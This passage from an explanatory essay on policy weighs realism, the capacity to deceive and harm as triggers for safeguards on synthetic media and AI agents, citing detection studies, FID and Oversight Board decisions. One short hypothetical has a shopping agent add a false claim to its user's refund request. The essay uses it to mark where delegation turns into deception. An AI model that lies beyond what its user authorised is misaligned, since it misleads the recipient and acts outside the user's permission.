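| Answers a clinic's phone | Spoken notice at the start | Not covered, because a phone call isn't online | Not covered if it only handles customer service |
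| Plays a character in a single-player game | Exempt if the AI is obvious to all players | Not covered unless it deceives players to sell something or win votes | Exempt if it keeps to the game and avoids certain sensitive topics |
| Acts as a companion in an app | Notice, with likely reminders | The same as for the game character | Notice if an adult could think it human, and always for known minors |

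New York's approach is simpler because the operator doesn't have to judge how human its product seems. But reminders may do little for people who know their companion is an AI and have become attached to it anyway. For them, the risk comes from the relationship, which even a companion that sounds artificial could exploit.

### Delegation and impersonation

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots can send email and buy things for their users. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a refund for a leaking kettle. The agent writes from the user's account, signs with the user's name and correctly says when the kettle broke. Most people would call this delegation. The shop wrongly believes the user typed the message, but it has the right facts and knows who wants the money.

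Now suppose the agent falsely adds that the leak ruined a child's birthday party. The user authorised the complaint but not the lie. The message is deceptive even though it comes from the right account and concerns a real kettle.

The user's permission isn't always enough, either. A survey participant may let an agent answer the questions, but the researcher is paying for that person's own opinions. A friend who receives a letter of condolence assumes the sender took the trouble to write it. In both cases the user has agreed, but the recipient is still misled about something that matters. Whether an agent is impersonating its user therefore depends on what the user authorised and what the recipient is relying on. How closely the agent copies the user's writing style matters only if the recipient would otherwise have noticed the agent's involvement.

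Offices dealt with a version of this problem long before AI. A secretary who signs a letter for an absent manager writes "p.p." beside the signature to show that somebody else signed with the manager's authority. The EU's rule requires a similar disclosure from AI agents.

Companies already disagree about how much access a user's permission gives an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose agent can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user. Realism in the usual sense is irrelevant to this dispute because no person at Amazon was talking to the agent.

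### Proof of who an agent works for

An agent's own disclosure is only as reliable as the agent. A scammer's agent can falsely claim to be human or to act for a bank. The Commission therefore mentions credentials that the recipient can verify, including digital statements held in the EU's planned identity wallets for people and businesses.

A bank or wallet provider could issue such a credential as a digitally signed statement that a certain agent acts for a certain customer and may spend up to €200. When the agent contacts a shop, it sends the statement along with proof that it is the agent named there. The shop's software checks both and accepts or refuses the order. Because nobody has to judge a voice, a face or a writing style, a genuine agent would pass even if it were clumsy, while a perfect imitation of a bank clerk would fail without the bank's credential.

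Some indirect evidence suggests that checking identity helps. Zhang and colleagues note that the survey platforms with the lowest failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. But these platforms differ in other ways too, and a verified person can still hand the survey to a chatbot. A named, properly authorised agent could also lie. And until most legitimate agents carry credentials, people can't treat a missing credential as a warning.

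Users could lose considerable privacy. A person can phone a clinic to ask about an abortion, or a lawyer to ask about divorce, without giving a name. They couldn't ask anonymously through an agent that had to name its user in every message. Shops could link enquiries from different sites, or charge more to someone whose agent has already shown interest. A company that can recognise agents can also block its competitors' agents, whatever its customers want.

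A credential could prove only that the agent acts for an adult who has authorised the payment, without naming that adult, and use a different identifier for each shop so that shops can't compare records. The issuer could keep the name and release it under a court order if something went wrong. This would suit a purchase or an enquiry fairly well. It fits less easily with the Commission's statement that agents should disclose the person they act for, if that means naming the person to everyone the agent contacts. It would also leave the issuer with a record of who each agent acts for, which a hacker or a government might want.

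## Should safeguards follow realism, the capacity to deceive, or the harm?

Restrictions should mostly depend on the harm and on whether people consented, because realism makes some harms much worse and others hardly worse. Realism is still useful for deciding what to label, and the capacity to deceive is a better guide to how carefully a developer should test a whole system before release.

### A simple model of harm

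Some made-up numbers show why realism matters so unevenly. Suppose the harm that a fake does per viewer is

harm = b(r) × L + K

Here r is how realistic the fake is, and b(r) is the share of viewers who believe it. L is the loss when a viewer believes it, and K is the harm it does even when everyone knows it is synthetic. The model is only an illustration and doesn't come from any study.

Suppose better rendering raises b from 0.4 to 0.6. The lower figure is close to the 42% of viewers the Warren deepfake deceived, and the higher is a guess.

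| Fake | L | K | Harm when b = 0.4 | Harm when b = 0.6 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud clip | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Intimate image | 2 | 10 | 10.8 | 11.2 | About 4% |

The intimate image does more harm than the fraud clip at both levels of realism, yet a rule based only on realism would treat them alike. Safeguards also affect them differently. If a label cut belief in the more realistic versions from 0.6 to 0.3, the harm from the fraud clip would fall from 6 to 3, but the harm from the intimate image would fall only from 11.2 to 10.6.

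The model holds K constant as realism rises, but a more lifelike nude may humiliate its subject more. If K rose from 10 to 13, the harm from the intimate image would rise by 31%, from 10.8 to 14.2, so realism would matter a good deal even without deception.

The model also covers only the harm that one fake does to or through its viewers, so it leaves out wider effects such as the liar's dividend. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, argues in *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) that such effects matter more in elections than isolated, highly deceptive deepfakes do. It bases this on more than three years of running a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes. If it is right, rules applied to one clip at a time will miss much of the problem, whichever variable they use.

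### Where realism helps and where it stops helping

Realism has the practical advantage that people can judge it from the output alone. A moderator can tell whether a video of a burning building looks like real footage without knowing who made it or why. A realism threshold also leaves cartoons and paintings unrestricted. When a fake does harm only if people believe it, realism is a rough guide to whether they will.

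Detection rates work less well for comparing models. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any image generator whose fakes people catch less than 60% of the time. Once every leading model falls below that threshold, the rule covers them all and no longer distinguishes among them. Three of the six generators that Tan and colleagues tested already fell below 60%. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help for long, because once people are guessing, more realistic images can't lower their accuracy much further.

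Those same models can still draw cartoons, however, so their outputs could still vary in realism even after the models had stopped differing in how realistic their output can be.

A regulator also can't assume that newer models are more realistic. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well 524 people could spot faces made by five generators, ranging from a 2020 system to the image generator in GPT-5. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from newer generators weren't necessarily harder to spot.

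Participants in most conditions improved after they learned which flaws to look for. When 342 of them took another test five months later, their accuracy hadn't fallen significantly. That is encouraging for public training, but it makes a realism threshold for safeguards harder to set. If realism means how hard people find it to spot a fake, training people makes the same images less realistic.

Whether a model counts as realistic can also depend on who is judging its output. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that people in their twenties scored 88.5% on a set of portraits, while people in their sixties scored 65.9%. With a threshold of 70%, the same generators would count as realistic for the older group but not for the younger one.

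The choice of pictures can also affect how well people detect fakes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately assembled 120 difficult images, and participants scored only 54%. Detection also varied by subject in Tan and colleagues' study, where participants missed 43% of the fake pictures of damaged electronics but 29% of the fake receipts.

A regulator could give every company the same test by fixing the audience, the pictures and the viewing time, much as crash tests fix the speed of the car. But the result would apply only to that audience and those pictures, and a forger could target different people with a more convincing picture.

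### Automated scores

Tests with people cost more than automated ones, as *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (2019) notes, so developers have good reason to want software that does the scoring. The best-known automated score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. To calculate it, researchers run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, a neural network trained to recognise objects. Inception turns each image into a long list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are:

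FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how the numbers in each set vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score means the sets are more alike.

FID compares sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular picture of the senator would fool anyone. The standard procedure in *HYPE* (2019), a study of human judgements of generated images, compared 50,000 generated images with 50,000 real ones. A generator that made the same flawless forgery 50,000 times would score badly because its output had no variety.

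FID can be a poor guide even for comparing whole models. *HYPE* ranked generators by how well their images fooled people and found that the ranking's correlation with FID was −0.029, where −1 would have meant perfect agreement. It evidently compared few generators, since a correlation of −0.609 with another score wasn't statistically significant.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) supports the same conclusion. The researchers found no strong correlation between human judgements and the usual Inception-based scores, except on one simple set of images. FID also favoured an older type of generator over diffusion models, the type behind many newer tools. Results were much better when they replaced Inception with a network trained on larger and more varied data. A regulator could use that version to compare models, but not to judge a single image.

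Other researchers have tried to score images individually, as in *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019). A developer could also ask a general-purpose AI model whether each image looks real. The researchers who compared age groups on portraits gave the same task to 19 such models, whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of the real photographs AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick detected only 9% of the portraits by ChatGPT-4o. When the researchers ran the test six times with different example pictures, a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the images on average, partly through random variation.

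Very accurate AI judges would cause a different problem by underestimating how realistic images look to people. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits it was shown, whereas people identified about 85%. If a developer used Fable's classifications to measure realism, every portrait would count as unrealistic, including those that fooled people. A realism threshold needs software that makes the same mistakes as people, but detectors are usually designed to avoid those mistakes.

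### What the capacity to deceive adds

Safeguards based on the capacity to deceive can cover media that are hard to judge by realism, such as conversation with a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, reports results for text alongside those for cloned voices and deepfakes. In one study it cites, people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

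However, such figures vary with the test and the user's instructions. GPT-4o did far worse in the Turing tests described earlier, and GPT-4.5 needed a persona to do well in them. To find out the most a model could do, a developer would have to guess the best instructions anyone might write for it.

Users also choose the lie, the victim and the moment, which no laboratory test can fully anticipate.

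Good tests are also expensive. The persuasion experiments needed thousands of paid participants, and a developer would have to repeat them for important new models and probably in several languages. The most realistic tests use people who don't know they are being tested, which was the main objection to the Reddit experiment.

These tests therefore suit decisions a company makes a few times a year, such as whether to release a voice cloner, but they are no use for filtering individual pictures. In the model's terms, the capacity to deceive is a better estimate of b than realism is, but it leaves out L and K. A system could be excellent at deceiving people about trivial things, or at making humiliating pictures that fool nobody.

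### The Oversight Board's argument for naming the harm

The Oversight Board is an outside body whose decisions on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind Meta. *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a seven-second clip made from real footage of Joe Biden putting an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to, and kissing her cheek. Someone had looped the moment of contact to make it look like groping, and the caption called Biden a paedophile.

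Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said. The clip used no AI and showed an action rather than speech, so Meta left it up. The Board agreed that the clip broke no rule but called the policy incoherent. It argued that the policy should not depend on how a video was made, because edits made without AI were more common and not necessarily less misleading. It also thought that platforms couldn't reliably tell AI edits from other edits at scale.

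The Board also held that preventing people from being misled isn't, by itself, a legitimate reason to restrict speech. It wanted Meta to specify the harms it was trying to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote. If a misleading video broke no other rule, the Board said, Meta should label it and leave it up.

Only the demand to name the harm counts against realism thresholds, because a threshold specifies how convincing a fake must be but not what anyone could lose by believing it. The point that a skilled editor can make a convincing fake without AI is not an objection, since a true realism threshold would cover that fake too.

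Realism also did little to settle whether the Biden clip should be removed. Most Board members thought viewers could easily see the looping, so the edit wasn't very realistic. A minority still wanted the clip removed, because people might take it as evidence of a serious crime.

In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Board asked Meta for a separate set of rules on AI content, which would cover labels, provenance and disclosure by users. It repeated that misleading people isn't in itself a reason to restrict expression. The request is consistent with the Board's earlier decision if a label tells viewers where a video came from and a restriction needs a further reason.

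### Harm rules need context

Rules based on harm and consent often require facts that the image or video doesn't show. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, another Board decision from 2026, concerned an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A person who reported it told the Board that it was an AI impersonation of a friend, made without the friend's consent.

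Meta's specialists left the video up and restricted it to adults. They had no sign that the woman was a real person, because nobody had reported being depicted in it. The friend had already closed her account. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and said Meta should treat AI-generated impersonation as "non-consensual by default".

That default is sensible, since it spares victims from finding and reporting every fake themselves. But somebody still has to establish that the video came from AI and that the woman exists. Meta worried that strangers could make false reports against material that consenting adults had shared. The Board's answer was to let people choose trusted friends or relatives to report on their behalf.

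A generator has even less information than Instagram did. It receives a photograph and a request, and the person in the photograph could be the user, a paid model or a former partner. A developer can ask for proof of consent before accepting the photograph, as OpenAI did with Sora 2's cameos. But the developer has no similar way to check whether a video of a collapsing bridge is for a film or a hoax, because the request could be the same for both.

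Lists of forbidden harms also have gaps. Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery doesn't protect people from having their actions or conduct fabricated. In September 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up. A realism threshold can cover a harm that nobody thought to list, which is a good reason to keep one for light safeguards such as labels.

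### What strict limits would cost

How much a realism threshold hinders users depends on the safeguard it triggers. A director who needs a crowd in a 1940s railway station wants the audience to forget that the crowd is synthetic. A hidden watermark would have almost no effect on the film, but a generator that refuses to produce lifelike people may be useless for it. A large studio could hire extras or an effects company instead, so a strict limit would most affect people with small budgets.

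Journalists sometimes need realism to protect their sources. For the 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, the film-makers disguised people fleeing anti-gay persecution by digitally covering their faces with those of volunteers. Viewers could still see fear and relief, which blurring would have hidden. A strict limit on realism would do less harm in a news reconstruction, where an obviously artificial picture may be better because nobody will mistake it for footage.

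A medical teacher with few photographs of a rare rash on dark skin might generate more. If the generated rashes looked artificial, students could learn to look for the wrong thing. A doctor would still have to check photorealistic images, because they could be medically wrong. The patients described earlier who have lost their speech want a cloned voice to be as close to their own as possible.

Satirists would lose the close imitation that *The Onion* defended. An exemption for satire would help, but a developer would have to recognise satire from a short request, and courts find it hard to recognise even when they have the finished work.

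Despite these drawbacks, a cap on realism would prevent only the harm that the extra realism adds. In the model, lowering b from 0.6 to 0.4 means that fakes deceive four viewers in ten instead of six, which prevents a third of the harm from the fraud clip and under 4% of the harm from the intimate image.

### Models that anyone can download

Strict limits also work poorly on models that people can run on their own computers. Kamali and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a downloadable generator, to make images that were more realistic than the original models' output. They merged versions that other users had trained on portraits and used small add-ons to introduce wrinkles or imitate an iPhone photograph. A developer could therefore release a model below a realism threshold, and users could then modify it to exceed that threshold.

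A regulator could require developers to test the most realistic version of a model that a skilled user could make. That would be a better test, but new add-ons appear after release, and the developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

Rules based on harm have the same weakness, since users can remove those filters too. Developers can leave sexual images out of the training data, which makes misuse harder but doesn't stop someone from training the model further. Rules for users and for the platforms that spread the results matter more for downloadable models than for hosted services.

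Hosted services don't block everything either. For their crisis videos, Liang and colleagues submitted frames from 1,830 real clips to each of nine generators. The four downloadable generators produced all the videos. The five hosted ones, whose filters rejected some requests, still produced about 8,700 of a possible 9,150 (95%). This is unsurprising because a request to animate a picture of a flood isn't harmful in itself. A strict realism limit would have stopped these videos, but it would also have stopped harmless videos of floods.

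### Three designs compared

Lawmakers and companies can combine these variables in different ways. A labels-only design requires a notice on realistic output but restricts nothing. A likeness design requires consent for realistic output that shows an identifiable person. A fixed ban prohibits certain content in any style. The hypothetical ban used here covers sexual images of children, sexual images of real people without their consent, and instructions for making biological weapons.

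| Content | Labels only | Realism and likeness | Fixed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of the senator taking cash | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Photorealistic version of the same scene | Label | Blocked unless parody is exempt | No effect |
| Realistic video of a bombed city | Label | No effect | No effect |
| Invented doctor selling a useless medicine | Label | No effect | No effect |
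| Photorealistic sexual image of a colleague | Label | Blocked without consent | Blocked without consent |
| Sexual cartoon of a colleague | No effect | No effect | Blocked without consent |
| Accurate diagram for making a toxin | No effect | No effect | Blocked |

Labels cover the widest range of realistic fakes and burden honest users least. They are the only safeguard considered here that covers fakes such as the bombed city and the invented doctor. They do little about sexual images, which cause most of the harm. Interface therefore wants labelling to have no influence on whether content is legal, because a label could otherwise become an excuse for publishing it.

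Labels can also become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many, according to evidence from Meta that the Oversight Board cited in the Biden decision. Partly for that reason, the Board advised against extending the policy to photographs for the time being. It also feared that inconsistent labelling would make unlabelled pictures look trustworthy.

Meta uses a narrower trigger that combines realism with harm. It may add an extra label to photorealistic images and video, or realistic audio, that create a "particularly high risk" of seriously deceiving the public about an important matter. This avoids labelling every realistic advert, but judging the risk requires knowledge of current events.

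In the Israel-Iran case, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of destruction in Haifa during the 2025 war. The video got more than 700,000 views, despite unrealistic white birds flying through the scene. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. When the Board took up the case, Meta's staff decided it was too late for a label to be useful.

EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, argues that Meta's threshold for labelling is too high. It wants Meta to label content whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That standard would probably have covered the Haifa video, but the Board says the existing rule should have covered it too. The bigger problem seems to be a lack of reviewers.

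Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a similar failure with altered protest footage. Meta's systems flagged the video and queued it for fact-checkers, who never reached it because of the "high volume of posts". About 100,000 people saw it. A lower threshold would have lengthened the queue unless Meta had also paid for more reviewers or better automatic labelling.

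The likeness design protects people better because it can stop an image before anyone sees it. Applying the rule only to realistic images is useful because otherwise cartoonists would need senators' permission to draw them. But the design still needs an exception for realistic satire, and it doesn't protect anyone from a convincing fake of a person who doesn't exist.

Fixed bans are the easiest of the three approaches to apply to both drawings and photographs, because nobody has to judge how real an image looks. Meta already has such a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" and doesn't require a complaint from the person shown. These bans make sense when the content does serious harm in any style and has few legitimate uses. The list of banned content has to stay short, because a ban on pictures of politicians taking bribes, for example, would stop a lot of satire as well as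 some lies.

A company could combine all three designs. It would apply the fixed bans first, then ask for consent for realistic images of real people, and label the remaining realistic output. A genuine photograph with a false caption would still get through, and so would a chatbot's invented statistics.
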